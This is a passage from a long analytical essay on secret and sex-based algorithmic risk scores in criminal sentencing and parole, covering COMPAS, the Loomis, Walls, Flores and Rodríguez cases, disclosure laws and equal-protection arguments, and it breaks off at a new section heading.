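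Secrecy limits how well a defendant can contest the result. Suppose Loomis had argued that his score should be lower because he had found a steady job. Northpointe says that problems with work and education count toward the violent-risk score, but the judge would not know how much they count, so could not tell how far the score should fall. Because the formula was secret, the two sides even disagreed about how COMPAS uses gender.

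Loomis also argued that COMPAS would fail the *Daubert* test, under which a trial judge examines whether a scientific method is reliable before letting a jury hear about it. The court did not decide this because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. It also said it could not assess the research on COMPAS, some of which was worrying. A 2007 report for California's prison system had found no sound evidence that different evaluators would rate the same person consistently, or that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. COMPAS did better in a 2010 validation study for the same agency, where its accuracy value for general reoffending was 0.70, the conventional standard, but its violence scale fell below that. The court left trial judges to weigh this research with the help of the written cautions.

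### When one answer is wrong

An invented tool shows what a defendant and a judge cannot check when the weights are hidden. It gives a defendant 2 points for being under 25, 1 point for each earlier arrest up to three, 1 point for being unemployed, and 3 points for ever having returned to custody while on parole. Scores of 0 to 3 are low risk, 4 to 6 medium, and 7 to 9 high. A 23-year-old man has two earlier arrests and no job, and his file shows a return to custody while on parole, so he scores 8 and is rated high risk.

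The parole entry is wrong because a clerk mixed up two files. The defendant has never been on parole. If the points are public, his lawyer can show the judge that the correct total is 5, which is medium risk. If the clerk had instead got the defendant's job wrong, the correct total would be 7, which is still high risk, and the lawyer could use the hearing for something else.

Now suppose the company keeps the points secret. The report lists the same four answers above the words "high risk". The man can still prove that the parole entry is false, but nobody in the courtroom can tell whether the error affected the rating. The judge can use the score anyway, throw it out or guess at a correction, and any of these could be wrong.

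Staff can correct the wrong answer and run the software again without disclosing anything. A judge could order this whenever a defendant proves an error, which would remove much of the unfairness in cases like this one. It would not show whether the formula is sound. Someone also has to agree to do it, and staff may see little point in a new assessment until the defendant shows that the error made a difference, which is hard without the weights.

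Glenn Rodríguez had this problem in New York. At 16 he took part in an armed robbery in which a car dealership employee died. Twenty-six years later, he had a job and a home waiting for him and had gone ten years without a disciplinary infraction. The parole board turned him down in July 2016, citing among other things his "high COMPAS risk score for prison misconduct". Rebecca Wexler, then a lawyer at the Legal Aid Society in New York City, told his story in *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017).

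On question 19 of New York's version of COMPAS, the evaluator must say whether the person appears "to have notable disciplinary issues". Rodríguez's evaluator had answered yes. Rodríguez had been in prison long enough to know other men with similar backgrounds, and they showed him their results. One man's results matched his on everything except question 19. When staff reassessed another man and changed only that answer from yes to no, his score fell from 8 to 1. Rodríguez also noticed that some men with violent incidents in the previous two years had low scores because their evaluators had answered no.

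This was about the best evidence he could have got, but it concerned another man's score. It persuaded a prison official, who wrote that September that the answer should be changed before the next hearing, but nobody reran the assessment. He went back to the board in January 2017 with the same score and had to argue that it did not describe him. The board released him, and he left prison in mid-May, according to The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), also by Wexler.

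The case offers evidence both for and against the final-say argument. The board had the power to disregard a bad score, and it eventually released him despite his. But it had the same power in July 2016, when it cited the score as a reason to keep him in prison. Wexler thinks the board might have released him much earlier if he had been able to challenge the score properly. That is plausible, though nobody can be sure what the board would have done.

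Publishing the weight of Question 19 would have shown everyone how much the score depended on the evaluator's answer, but it would not have settled whether that answer was right, because the question also calls for an opinion.

Publishing a scoring system's weights makes errors easier to find if someone checks, but it does not prevent them. In at least one case, an error in a published system led to the release of a man who committed a murder while on bail.

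### What should a judge do with a secret score?

Judges in Wisconsin get a written notice that the company has kept the weights in its risk formula secret, but it is not obvious what a sensible judge should do about that.

In the New York study of COMPAS, about 54 percent of people rated high risk and 33 percent of those rated medium risk were rearrested. The 54 percent already includes people whom staff had rated high by mistake. If mistakes are about as common now as they were in the study, a judge who has a similar local figure and knows nothing else about the case has no reason to lower it just because the formula is secret.

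Once the defendant proves an error in his file, he is no longer a typical high scorer, because most high scorers did not have that error in theirs. The best estimate of his risk might still be 54 percent, or it might be 33 percent or lower, depending on how much the wrong answer counted toward his score. Unless the judge has the formula's weights, the judge knows that the score may be off but can't work out by how much.

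Loomis's judge was in a worse position. Without a Wisconsin validation study, he had no local rearrest rate to start from and no way to adjust one.

A judge can always ignore the score without knowing the formula. But if careful judges ignore it, the judges most likely to use it will be those least troubled by not knowing how it works. If courts want judges to give a score some weight, those judges need a way to decide how much.

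### Kansas and New York

Other defendants have won more access than Loomis did. John Keith Walls pleaded no contest to making a criminal threat in Kansas, and his presumptive sentence was probation. Staff assessed him with the LSI-R, the questionnaire from the *Malenchik* case in Indiana, and rated him high risk. That allowed the judge to put him under community corrections instead of the court's probation officers. Walls thought the rating was wrong because he had only nonviolent misdemeanors on his record and no drug or alcohol problem. His lawyer asked for the completed assessment but got the cover page, which showed only totals under general headings.

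In *State of Kansas v. John Keith Walls* (2017), the Kansas Court of Appeals vacated Walls's sentence, holding that state law and due process both entitled him to see the questions, his answers and the points for each one. Because the LSI-R adds up its items, those points would show how much a disputed answer had contributed to his total. Loomis could not make this kind of check because the weights were hidden.

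The ruling is narrow in two ways. The judges excluded proprietary material from their order, noting that Walls had not asked for any. The score also had more legal force than the one in *Loomis*. Kansas law allowed community corrections only for people whom the LSI-R rated at moderate risk or above, so the judge could not choose that form of supervision while disregarding the score. The appeals court stressed that the judge had been required to rely on the score. But the court also cited a broader principle from Kansas cases, that defendants need an effective opportunity to rebut allegations likely to affect the sentence, and this could cover scores that are not binding.

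The prisoners in a New York lawsuit, *Flores v. Stanford*, challenged the formula itself. They were serving life sentences for crimes committed before they turned 18, and the parole board had repeatedly refused to release them. They argued, among other things, that COMPAS sometimes counts youth against a person. One of them, L'Mani Delima, had been convicted at 13, and at 26 he had a high risk score for felony violence and had been denied parole three times. Northpointe's earlier disclosures confirmed that age was an input but did not show how much it counted.

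In February 2021 the court ordered Northpointe to hand over its norming data and the statistical models behind its scales for general and violent reoffending. Only the lawyers and approved experts could see them. Northpointe then tried to keep the material from the prisoners' expert, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who had said publicly that someone should put the company out of business. The company argued that giving her access would threaten its existence.

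Judge Judith McCarthy was uneasy about Rudin's remarks but ruled against the company in *Flores v. Stanford* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, September 2021). Rudin had never worked for a competitor and had sworn to obey the court's confidentiality orders. The prisoners' lawyers could not understand the models without her. If she leaked them, the harm would be financial, and courts can compensate for that. McCarthy let Rudin have the material on paper, barred her from copying or scanning it, and told her to destroy her notes afterward.

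The order shows that a court can open a secret formula to scrutiny without publishing it, but that doing so can take a lot of work. The prisoners had sued in March 2018, three and a half years before the order. Paper is adequate for a list of weights but poorly suited to examining a large dataset. The prisoners themselves still may not see what their expert sees.

It is also unclear how much the formula will explain. Northpointe pointed out that seven of the eight named plaintiffs had favorable COMPAS risk scores when the board denied them parole, so a high score probably wasn't what kept those seven in prison. The court denied class certification in February 2023 but left the plaintiffs free to try again, and the case was in mediation that May. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Flores v. Stanford* still listed it as ongoing in June 2026.

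### Attempts to reconstruct COMPAS

Before they had any access to the formula, Rudin and her co-authors tried to reconstruct it. According to McCarthy's ruling, they did not succeed. Part of their aim was only to establish limits on how much COMPAS could be relying on particular groups of inputs.

Other researchers tried to match the tool's accuracy without knowing its weights. Justice Abrahamson cited a 2014 study by Sheldon Zhang and colleagues, in which a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests predicted as well as COMPAS. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested a formula that used only age and number of previous convictions on the Florida records that ProPublica had collected. It was right about 67 percent of the time, compared with about 65 percent for COMPAS.

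These results are old and concern earlier versions of the tool, but they weaken the case for secrecy. If two facts from a court file predict about as well as the commercial product, a court can get similar accuracy without a secret formula.

They do not help a defendant challenge a particular score. Two formulas can be equally accurate and still disagree about many people. For example, if each formula is wrong about 33 of 100 defendants, and never about the same ones, they disagree about 66. If COMPAS rates a defendant high and the two-fact formula rates him low, it is worth telling the judge that reasonable methods differ about him, but he still does not know why COMPAS rated him high or whether it used the right facts.

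### Do courts need to see the formula?

Defenders of secret tools can reply that a court should care whether a score predicts well, and that researchers can test this without the weights, using only people's scores and what they did afterward. This reply is correct but limited. New York officials checked calibration this way, and ProPublica used the same kind of data to find that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to have been rated high risk. Northpointe disputed the analysis, but keeping its formula secret did not prevent the debate. A court might reasonably prefer a well-tested secret formula to an untested open one.

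An outcome study measures performance across many people, though, so it can miss an error that affects only a few. Suppose a software mistake gives one defendant in 200 a meaningless score. Even if all those scores lead to wrong predictions, overall accuracy falls by at most half a percentage point, too little for most studies to detect. Yet a county that assesses 10,000 people a year would give 50 of them meaningless scores. A study also tests only the version of the tool in use at the time. If the company later changes a secret weight, an outsider may have no way of knowing that the results no longer apply.

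Inspecting a program's source code can reveal things that nobody thought to test for. New York City's medical examiner spent years refusing to release the code for its DNA software, which the city had developed with public money. When a federal judge ordered its release to one defendant, expert witnesses quickly found an undisclosed function that was likely to help prosecutors, Washington Monthly reports. The software was a different and more complicated kind of program than a risk score. But the agency had no commercial interest to protect, so its resistance suggests that code is not always kept secret for commercial reasons.

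Another reply is that human reasoning is hidden too, since nobody can inspect how much weight a judge gives each factor. This is a fair point, and parole boards are a good example. Heller, Green and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Fairer Parole Process*, reviewed a sample of New York parole interviews and found that in 40 percent of them the board had denied parole at least partly because of ill-defined concerns about public safety. But researchers can use outcome data to test human decisions as well as risk tools. *An algorithmic assessment of parole decisions* used the arrest records of people whom the New York board released between 2012 and 2015 to estimate the effect of selecting people by predicted risk instead. It conservatively estimated that the board could have more than doubled its release rate without more crime.

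So a court that replaced a secret formula with an unaided human would not necessarily get better decisions or clearer reasons. But the two kinds of opacity call for different responses, because Northpointe could disclose the weights in its formula, while no one can write down the exact weights in a judge's head. A secret score also doesn't make the judge's own reasoning any easier to see, so a defendant whose judge uses one faces two hidden processes.

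The reply also creates a problem for the final-say argument, which relies on the judge giving reasons that would justify the decision without the score. If judges' real reasons are unknowable, their stated reasons are weak evidence that the score did no harm.

### Can companies afford disclosure?

Companies say they need secrecy to stay in business, and their concern has some basis. The weights in a simple risk tool might fit on an index card, so a single leak could reveal the whole formula. If competitors could copy a formula, companies might also be less willing to pay for the research behind it.

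But trade secret law mainly protects companies from competitors, and a defendant is not a competitor. In ordinary business lawsuits, judges often let the other side see trade secrets under a protective order, which limits who may see them and penalizes anyone who leaks them. A federal judge in Delaware once ordered Coca-Cola to hand over its secret formula under such an order. Wexler (2018) argues in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* that companies should have no special privilege to withhold trade secrets in criminal cases. Under such a privilege, a defendant often has to show that the hidden material could be necessary to the defense, which is hard to do without seeing it.

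Protective orders can fail. Coca-Cola was worried enough about a leak that it conceded some disputed facts instead of complying. Wexler admits that people cheat and that an expert witness may work for a rival. She answers that the company can sue over a leak, and that an imperfect remedy for the company does not justify withholding evidence from someone facing prison. I expect most people would agree if they imagined themselves as the defendant.

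Some companies disclose their methods and still find customers. Defendants can examine the source code of STRmix, a DNA program with a claimed 54 percent of the American market in 2017, under a protective order. Its developer said that the business depends on training and support. HunchLab, which sold crime forecasts to police, used open code and said that very little of its work went into the predictive model. Neither company sold risk scores to courts, but the PSA, an open risk score funded by a foundation, has also spread widely. Natalie Ram argues in *Innovating Criminal Justice* that well-designed tools can be produced without secrecy.

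Another worry is that defendants would game a published formula. That is a reason for caution about interview answers, which a person can slant, but a weak reason to hide the weight of a criminal record, because defendants can't erase an old conviction by learning how much it adds to their score.

### Disclosure laws

Idaho passed a disclosure law for pretrial tools in 2019. The public may inspect the data and records that developers used to build and validate a tool, and defendants may review all the calculations and data behind their own scores. Nobody may invoke trade secrecy to withhold the development and validation records in a lawsuit or prosecution. A section of California's Penal Code requires pretrial agencies to publish the items, scoring and weights of their tools and to validate the tools regularly. Nguyen and colleagues use that section as an example of elaborate state regulation.

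Both laws apply before trial, so neither would have helped a defendant at sentencing, like Loomis, or a prisoner at a parole hearing, like Rodríguez. In 2017 Wexler proposed a broader rule, in which legislatures would let criminal courts protect valid trade secrets only with a protective order. European law gives people rights to an explanation of some automated decisions. In 2025 Nguyen and colleagues wrote that experts could still inspect some American tools only if a judge ordered it, during a trial and under the owner's security conditions.

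Publishing a formula is more practical than giving access to it by court order. Rudin could study COMPAS because the prisoners in *Flores* had lawyers who fought for years to get her the material. A defendant at a bail hearing that lasts a few minutes has no time for a legal fight like that, but a public defender with a published points table can check the score before the judge calls the case.

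## Gender in the score: accuracy against equal treatment

A defendant who can read a tool's formula can see whether his sex affects his score, and he may object if it does, even if the score is accurate. Men reoffend more often than women with similar records. Leaving sex out of a tool therefore tends to overstate women's risk, but including it means giving a man and a woman with the same record different scores. Defenders of sex-based scores cite both accuracy and the judge's final say. Whether accuracy justifies these scores depends on how the tool uses sex.

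### Three ways to use sex

Suppose a tool gives points for age and criminal record, and a man and a woman of the same age with identical records each get 12 points. The county's past cases include 1,000 people with 12 points, 800 men and 200 women. Police later arrested 400 of the men (50 percent) and 70 of the women (35 percent). A tool that ignored sex would put both defendants' risk of arrest at 47 percent, the rate for all 1,000 people. That is 3 percentage points too low for the man but 12 too high for the woman, because most of the people in the data are men.

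The developers could make sex a predictor, with a weight like any other fact. If they add 3 points for being male and call everyone with 14 or more points high risk, the man has 15 points and is high risk. The woman still has 12 and is medium risk.

They could instead leave the points unchanged and use separate cut-offs, so that high risk starts at 12 points for men and 15 for women. The man is again high risk and the woman medium. Separate formulas go further by giving each fact a different weight for each sex. Suppose each earlier arrest adds 2 points for a man and 1 for a woman, while a drug problem adds 1 for a man and 3 for a woman. With four arrests and no drug problem, the man gets 8 points and the woman 4, but with one arrest and a drug problem, he gets 3 and she gets 4.

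With separate norming groups, both defendants keep their 12 points, but the software ranks the man against men and the woman against women. Women's totals tend to be lower, so 12 points is more unusual for a woman. If 64 percent of men and 84 percent of women in the norming groups have fewer than 12 points, he falls in the seventh decile of men and she falls in the ninth decile of women.

| How the tool uses sex | The man's result | The woman's result |
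|---|---|---|
| Not at all (ranked in a group that is half men, half women) | 8 out of 10 | 8 out of 10 |
| As a predictor | High risk | Medium risk |
| Separate cut-offs | High risk | Medium risk |
| Separate norming groups | 7 out of 10 | 9 out of 10 |

Using sex as a predictor lowers the woman's result relative to the man's, and ranking her against other women raises it. The 9 is correct as a rank, since few women in the norming group have records like hers. It would do little harm if the report also included the rearrest rate for women with her score, which is 35 percent. But a judge who sees only the scores will probably think a woman with a 9 is more dangerous than a man with a 7, when in this county the reverse is true.

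### Which tools use sex

Several of the best-known tools, including the PSA, the LSI-R and the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which federal probation officers use to plan supervision, leave sex out. Others include it. Nguyen and colleagues reported in 2025 that regulations in Pennsylvania and California listed sex and age as risk factors, while regulations in Illinois and Oregon listed neither. PATTERN, the tool for federal prisoners developed under the First Step Act of 2018, has separate scales for men and women. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's claim that risk tools do not use gender as a predictor is therefore too broad.

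COMPAS belongs with the tools that use separate norming groups, since by default it ranks men against men and women against women.

Laws against discrimination do not settle whether a risk formula may use sex. A New Jersey statute bars gender discrimination in pretrial release recommendations, and Nguyen and colleagues read it as a rule against using sex in the formula. They read similar words in an Illinois statute as being about equal results for groups. A tool that ignores sex and overstates women's risk could satisfy the first reading but fail the second.

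### What the court approved in *Loomis*

The two sides in *Loomis* disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis argued that the tool treated being male as a factor that predicts crime. His expert believed the tool considered gender, but the expert did not know how. The state replied in the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Brief of Plaintiff-Respondent* (2016) that the assessment does not ask for gender and that the software uses it only to compare men with men and women with women. Northpointe had an assessment designed for women, but the state did not use it in presentence reports. Because the formula was a trade secret, the justices could not check who was right.

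The Wisconsin Department of Corrections' draft report *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups* indicates that the state had been ranking people against Northpointe's composite group. This does not settle the dispute, because a composite group can still have separate tables for men and women.

If Loomis was right, being a man raised his score. The state's lawyers said it lowered his score, which would have been higher if the software had compared him with a mixed group. If they were right, Loomis was objecting to something that had helped him, and a woman with the same record would have had reason to complain instead.

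The state defended the practice by comparing risk to height. In its example, a six-foot man is slightly taller than the male average of 5'10" but much taller than the average of 5'8" for men and women together. The state argued that comparing him with the mixed group would exaggerate how tall he is.

This is a good illustration of ranking, but the man is six feet tall in either group. His rank among men is a poor substitute for his height if someone needs to know whether he can reach a high shelf. A six-foot woman is exceptionally tall for a woman, but she can't reach any higher than he can. Similarly, a judge who wants to know how likely a person is to reoffend needs an estimate of that likelihood, but norming by sex shows only how the person's risk compares with that of others of the same sex.

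The Wisconsin Supreme Court did not decide which account of the tool's use of gender was correct, so it approved that use without knowing whether it raised or lowered Loomis's score. The court said that any risk tool that fails to distinguish men from women will misclassify both, and concluded that using gender promotes accuracy, which benefits defendants as well as the justice system. This is a reasonable defense of using sex as a predictor but a poor one of the method the state described. Ranking women against other women raises their scores, even though a sex-blind tool already overstates their risk.

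Loomis relied on *State v. Harris* (2010), a Wisconsin case that recognized a due process right not to be sentenced on the basis of gender. Harris was unemployed while his child's mother worked, and he said the judge had penalized him for being a stay-at-home father. He lost because the record showed that he was not his daughter's main caregiver and had not been a responsible father. The *Loomis* court reasoned that COMPAS's use of gender likewise had a factual basis.

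The comparison is weak because the facts in *Harris* were about Harris, while the fact in *Loomis* was that men in general reoffend more often. A right not to be sentenced on the basis of gender gives defendants little protection if facts about a whole gender can override it.

The court also held that Loomis had not proved that Judge Horne relied on gender. Horne never mentioned gender, but he could have relied on it without knowing it. If a tool adds 3 points for being male, a judge who relies on the total also relies on those 3 points. The court looked for evidence in Horne's remarks, but the software would have made any adjustment for gender.

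The court noted that Loomis did not claim a violation of equal protection, the constitutional guarantee that most directly limits unequal treatment by sex. The ruling therefore leaves open whether gender-based risk scores violate that guarantee.

### Do sex-blind scores overstate women's risk?

The Wisconsin court was right that ignoring sex can produce inaccurate scores. The best evidence comes from a 2016 study of 14,310 federal offenders by Jennifer Skeem, John Monahan and Christopher Lowenkamp, summarized in Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment*. The PCRA predicted arrests well for both sexes, but men were 1.53 times as likely as women with the same score to be arrested for any crime, and 2.27 times as likely to be arrested for a violent one. Men with a "moderate" score, from 10 to 12, had a 52 percent chance of rearrest, compared with 37 percent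 for women. The researchers had expected to find little gender bias.

The study also suggests how separate norming groups would affect rankings. Women scored about a third of a standard deviation lower on average, entirely because men had longer criminal histories. If both sexes' scores follow bell curves of the same width, the median man's score is higher than about 63 percent of women's scores. Ranking each sex separately would then give a man with that score a 5 or 6 and a woman with the same score a 7, although her risk is lower.

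Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, found a similar pattern for COMPAS in Broward County, Florida. More than 60 percent of men with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with less than 50 percent of women with the same score. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5, and this two-point gap persisted across the scale. Women made up less than a fifth of the defendants in the data (1,395 of 7,214, according to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, 2019).

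Corbett-Davies and Goel call the Broward scores gender-neutral and recommend accounting for gender to correct them. But COMPAS's default norming would by itself make a woman with a score of 7 less risky than a man with the same score. If Broward used the default, some of the difference in risk between women and men with the same score came from the norming. Corbett-Davies and Goel also credit Wisconsin with avoiding the problem by using gender-specific tools. If the state described its practice correctly to the court, it had done nothing to avoid the problem and may have made it worse.

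The PSA seems to have a smaller problem. *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (2020) describes its violence score as harsher for women. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) found that men in Kentucky data consistently reoffended violently at higher rates than women with the same score, but judged the rates close enough to count as calibrated. The gap runs in the same direction as in the other studies. The two findings are compatible because reasonable people can disagree about when the gap is large enough to matter.

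Researchers have tested few tools for this kind of bias. Skeem and her co-authors did not know whether the LSI-R also overstates women's risk, or whether tools that include gender do better. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) claims more confidently that adding sex to a model will usually correct the error. This should work in principle if the developers have enough data on women.

### Two meanings of equal treatment

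Supporters and opponents of including sex in the formula can both say they are asking for equal treatment. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that a court should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then apply one threshold to everyone. The threshold depends on how bad detention is compared with the crime it might prevent. If preventing a crime is worth two and a half times the harm of detaining someone, the court should detain people whose risk is at least 1 divided by 2.5, or 40 percent.

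In the invented county, a sex-blind tool estimates a 47 percent risk for everyone with 12 points, so the court detains both the man and the woman. A tool that uses sex puts his risk at 50 percent and hers at 35, so under the same threshold the court detains him and releases her. Corbett-Davies and Goel say that ignoring sex here would discriminate against women, since the court would detain low-risk women while releasing more dangerous men. They add that counting sex would let courts detain fewer people with no loss of public safety.

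Suppose police rearrest 42 percent of men with 10 points and 27 percent of women with the same score, again with four men for every woman. A sex-blind tool puts all of them at 39 percent, and the court releases them. A tool that uses sex puts the men at 42 percent, and the court jails them. Each of these men would be at home if he were a woman with the same record, even though the court applies the same threshold to everyone.

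### The constitutional objection

The U.S. Supreme Court allows the government to treat men and women differently only if doing so is substantially related to achieving an important government interest. Courts call this intermediate scrutiny. Preventing crime is an important interest, so the dispute is about how closely sex has to correlate with the risk.

In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state's statistics showed that police had arrested about 2 percent of young men for drunk driving, compared with 0.18 percent of young women. The Court refused to let "loose-fitting generalities" about groups override equal protection. Loomis cited the case to argue that a generalization about gender can be accurate and still unconstitutional.

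The relative sex difference in *Craig* was about eleven to one, much larger than the 1.4 to one in the PCRA study for people at moderate risk. But 98 percent of the young men in *Craig* had done nothing to justify the rule, while about half of the moderate-risk men in the PCRA study were rearrested. The beer law also went by sex and age alone, whereas a risk tool uses sex to adjust an estimate that depends mostly on a person's record. The last two differences make a risk tool easier to defend than the beer law, but they do not help the man with 10 points, because his sex still decided his case.

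*United States v. Virginia* (1996) is harder to distinguish. The Virginia Military Institute admitted only men, and the state argued that its harsh training would not suit most women. The Court held that even if this was true, Virginia could not exclude the women who had the will and ability to complete the training. *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms*, by the law professor Deborah Hellman, contrasts this rule with the different physical training requirements the institute may still set for women and men, which courts accept as reflecting "real differences".

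The state treats both a man who will never reoffend and a woman who would have done well at the institute according to what is typical of their sex. But she can prove herself by taking the course, while he cannot prove at a bail hearing what he will do next year. Any forecast about him has to rely on how other people behaved, which leaves the question of whether those people may be grouped by sex.

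The law professor Sonja Starr argued in *Evidence-Based Sentencing and the Scientific Rationalization of Discrimination* (2014) that risk scores based on demographic and socioeconomic traits violate equal protection and are bad policy. She called sentencing by such scores "otherwise-condemned discrimination, sanitized by scientific language". She pointed out that if a tool includes gender, a man always gets a higher score than an otherwise identical woman.

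Norming needs the same scrutiny, even though it looks more neutral. Starr (2023) discusses the National Football League's concussion settlement, in which doctors could compare a Black former player's cognitive test results with those of other Black people. Because the comparison assumed a lower starting point, he had to do worse than a white player to qualify for compensation. Since 1991, Congress has forbidden employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex. That law does not apply to courts, but it shows that American law has already treated separate norming groups and cut-offs as discrimination.

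Melissa Hamilton, a law professor whom the Wisconsin court quoted, replied that it is unjust to ignore gender when predicting reoffending. The state's brief cites her for a Florida study in which long sentences were associated with lower rates of violent reoffending among men and higher rates among women. If that pattern is general, a single formula for both groups misjudges how sentence length relates to risk as well as the overall level of risk, and adding a few points for men would not fix both errors.

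Hamilton's reply is a strong policy argument, but it does not resolve the constitutional objection, because correcting women's scores can raise men's. Skeem and her co-authors cite a possible compromise in which women receive lighter sentences that reflect their lower risk, as long as men's sentences stay proportionate to their crimes and records. This protects men from extra punishment but still gives a man and a woman different sentences for the same conduct, so a strict reader of *Virginia* would reject it.

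Hellman (2020), in *Sex, Causation, and Algorithms*, proposes that courts instead ask why sex predicts the outcome. If the likely reason is an earlier injustice, using sex would compound it, and courts should presume that the state may not do so. This test explains why some accurate generalizations seem worse than others. But it is hard to apply to reoffending, because men's higher rates could have many causes and people disagree about which are injustices.

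The U.S. Supreme Court left the question open when it declined to hear Loomis's case. Hellman argues that the growing use of sex as a factor in state risk tools increases the pressure on the Court to answer it.

### Why tools leave out race

No major American risk tool counts race as a predictor. Courts apply strict scrutiny to racial classifications, a tougher test than the one for sex. After *Buck v. Davis* (2017), a risk score that used race seems very unlikely to pass that test.

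Duane Buck, who is Black, was convicted of murder in Texas. The jury could sentence him to death only if it found that he was likely to be violent again. His own lawyer called a psychologist who thought Buck was unlikely to be violent again but also testified that being Black made future violence statistically more likely. The jury sentenced him to death. The U.S. Supreme Court held that Buck's lawyer had been ineffective, and Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the law punishes people "for what they do, not who they are." The case concerned a lawyer's mistake, not a risk tool, but a formula that added points for being Black would rest on the same claim the psychologist made.

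Roberts's principle would seem to cover men too. Being male is not something a person does.

Defenders of using gender but not race in risk scores can point to evidence that leaving out race reduces accuracy less. In a study of 34,794 Black and white federal offenders described in the Administrative Office of the United States Courts' *Federal Post Conviction Risk Assessment Research Compendium* (2018), the same score on the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA) meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups. The PCRA therefore had no racial gap to correct, but men and women with the same score did differ in their chance of rearrest.

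*A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* reports that an analysis of the PSA in Kentucky found that adding race would have improved its predictions. If accuracy were enough to justify using gender, it would also justify using race in Kentucky. Very few people who defend gender in risk scores would accept that, so the rest must be relying on something besides accuracy.

One candidate is data quality, since the tools predict arrests rather than crimes. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a model that uses race may predict arrests better but describe people's behavior less accurately. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) that correcting for such distortions need not make predictions of actual reoffending less accurate.

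The same worry could apply to sex. If police tend to let women off, a tool that lowers women's scores builds that leniency into the forecast. But the gap between men and women in the PCRA study was widest for violent crime, which police usually have less room to overlook than minor drug use. This suggests that policing could explain some of the gap, but not all of it.

History is probably the better reason to treat racial weights as worse than gender weights. Under Hellman's test, the presumption against using a trait clearly applies to racial differences in arrest, because generations of discrimination in policing, housing and schooling are probably part of the cause. It is much harder to argue that men's higher rate of violence results from injustice against men. This distinction is principled, but it does not show that gender weights are acceptable. It also has little to do with the court's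 reasoning in *Loomis*, which was about accuracy.

Nguyen and colleagues describe an experiment in which most lay participants wanted race, sex and age kept out of the formula. But the results also suggested that sex and age, unlike race, can affect whether people consider two defendants similar enough to deserve similar scores. The participants may have had the same difficulty as the courts.

### Age, employment and untested groups

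Age gets the least constitutional protection of the three traits. The government needs only a rational reason for using it, and most risk tools use it. Unlike sex-based rules, age-based rules even out over a lifetime, because everyone who lives long enough is first young and then old. But judges often see youth as a reason for leniency, because young people are less mature, while in a risk tool youth raises the risk score.

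Including a trait in a risk score also does not guarantee that the score will be calibrated for it. The PCRA counts age, yet it overstates the risk of people over 40 and understates the risk of people aged 25 and younger, according to the Administrative Office of the United States Courts. Its developers apparently gave age too little weight.

Employment is not a protected characteristic. Unlike sex, it can change, so it is useful for planning supervision. It is more troubling as a reason for a longer sentence. A person may lose a job because of the arrest itself, and someone with savings or a helpful family can find another more easily. Illinois requires its statewide pretrial tool not to discriminate by socioeconomic status, education or neighborhood. Most legal challenges to such factors must rely on statutes like this one, since the Constitution gives poor defendants little protection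 against unequal treatment.

A tool can also be unfair to a group without using any trait that identifies the group. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, objected that Canada's prison service was assessing him with tools that nobody had shown to be valid for Indigenous people. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the service had broken a statutory duty to take all reasonable steps to ensure its information about prisoners was accurate. Officials had known of the concern for years and had not done the research to address it.

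The court rejected Ewert's constitutional claims and did not find that the tools were biased. But it was enough for him to show that the service kept using the tools without checking them. He did not have to prove that they were wrong about Indigenous prisoners, or that a particular official had relied on a bad score. Loomis had to show what had influenced one judge, which is much harder. A duty like Canada's would also have suited the dispute over gender, because it would have required Wisconsin to find out whether its norming made women's scores more accurate or less.

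### Can the judge undo the classification?

Defenders of the final-say argument would answer these objections by saying that the judge sees the whole person and can discount the score. The U.S. Supreme Court once accepted a similar argument about race, so that whether an admissions system was constitutional depended partly on whether a person or a formula weighed the trait. In 2003 it struck down a University of Michigan admissions system that gave applicants from underrepresented minorities 20 points, but upheld the law school's system, in which staff considered race as one factor while reading the whole application.

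A risk tool that adds points for being male looks more like the University of Michigan's undergraduate admissions system, which the Supreme Court struck down in *Gratz v. Bollinger*, than the law school's system, which it upheld in *Grutter v. Bollinger*. This is true even if a judge reads the rest of the file afterward. The law school's staff knew they were considering race and could decide how much it mattered for each applicant, but a judge with a COMPAS chart may not know whether sex affected the score at all. In 2023 the Court ended the law school's approach too, in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. Those rulings concerned race, and the Court could be more forgiving about sex, but they offer little support for the idea that a human's judgment makes a classification acceptable.

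*Buck* gives even less support to relying on the judge's final say. The jurors were free to ignore what the psychologist said about race, and Texas argued that it had come up only briefly. Roberts wrote that "some toxins can be deadly in small doses," and the Court did not accept that the testimony was harmless.

A judge's discretion could still correct some inaccurate scores. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that, at least anecdotally, some judges mentally reduce women's scores when making pretrial decisions. This is sensible if the tool ignores sex. In the invented county, a judge would be right to lower the estimated risk for a woman with 12 points from 47 percent to 35. If the tool already uses sex as a predictor, a judge who makes the same reduction counts it twice. If the tool ranks women only against other women, the judge has to realize that the woman's 9 represents a lower risk than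 the man's 7. A judge who doesn't know which method the tool uses can't know whether or how to adjust the score.

Printing the rearrest rate for each sex beside the score would solve that problem, but it would also make the unequal treatment visible. In Wisconsin, a judge who told a man that he was going to prison partly because men reoffend more often than women would risk an appeal under *Harris*. After *Loomis*, a judge can cite a score that includes the same generalization, and the defendant will struggle to prove that his sex affected the sentence at all.

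## What judges do when they are given an advisory score

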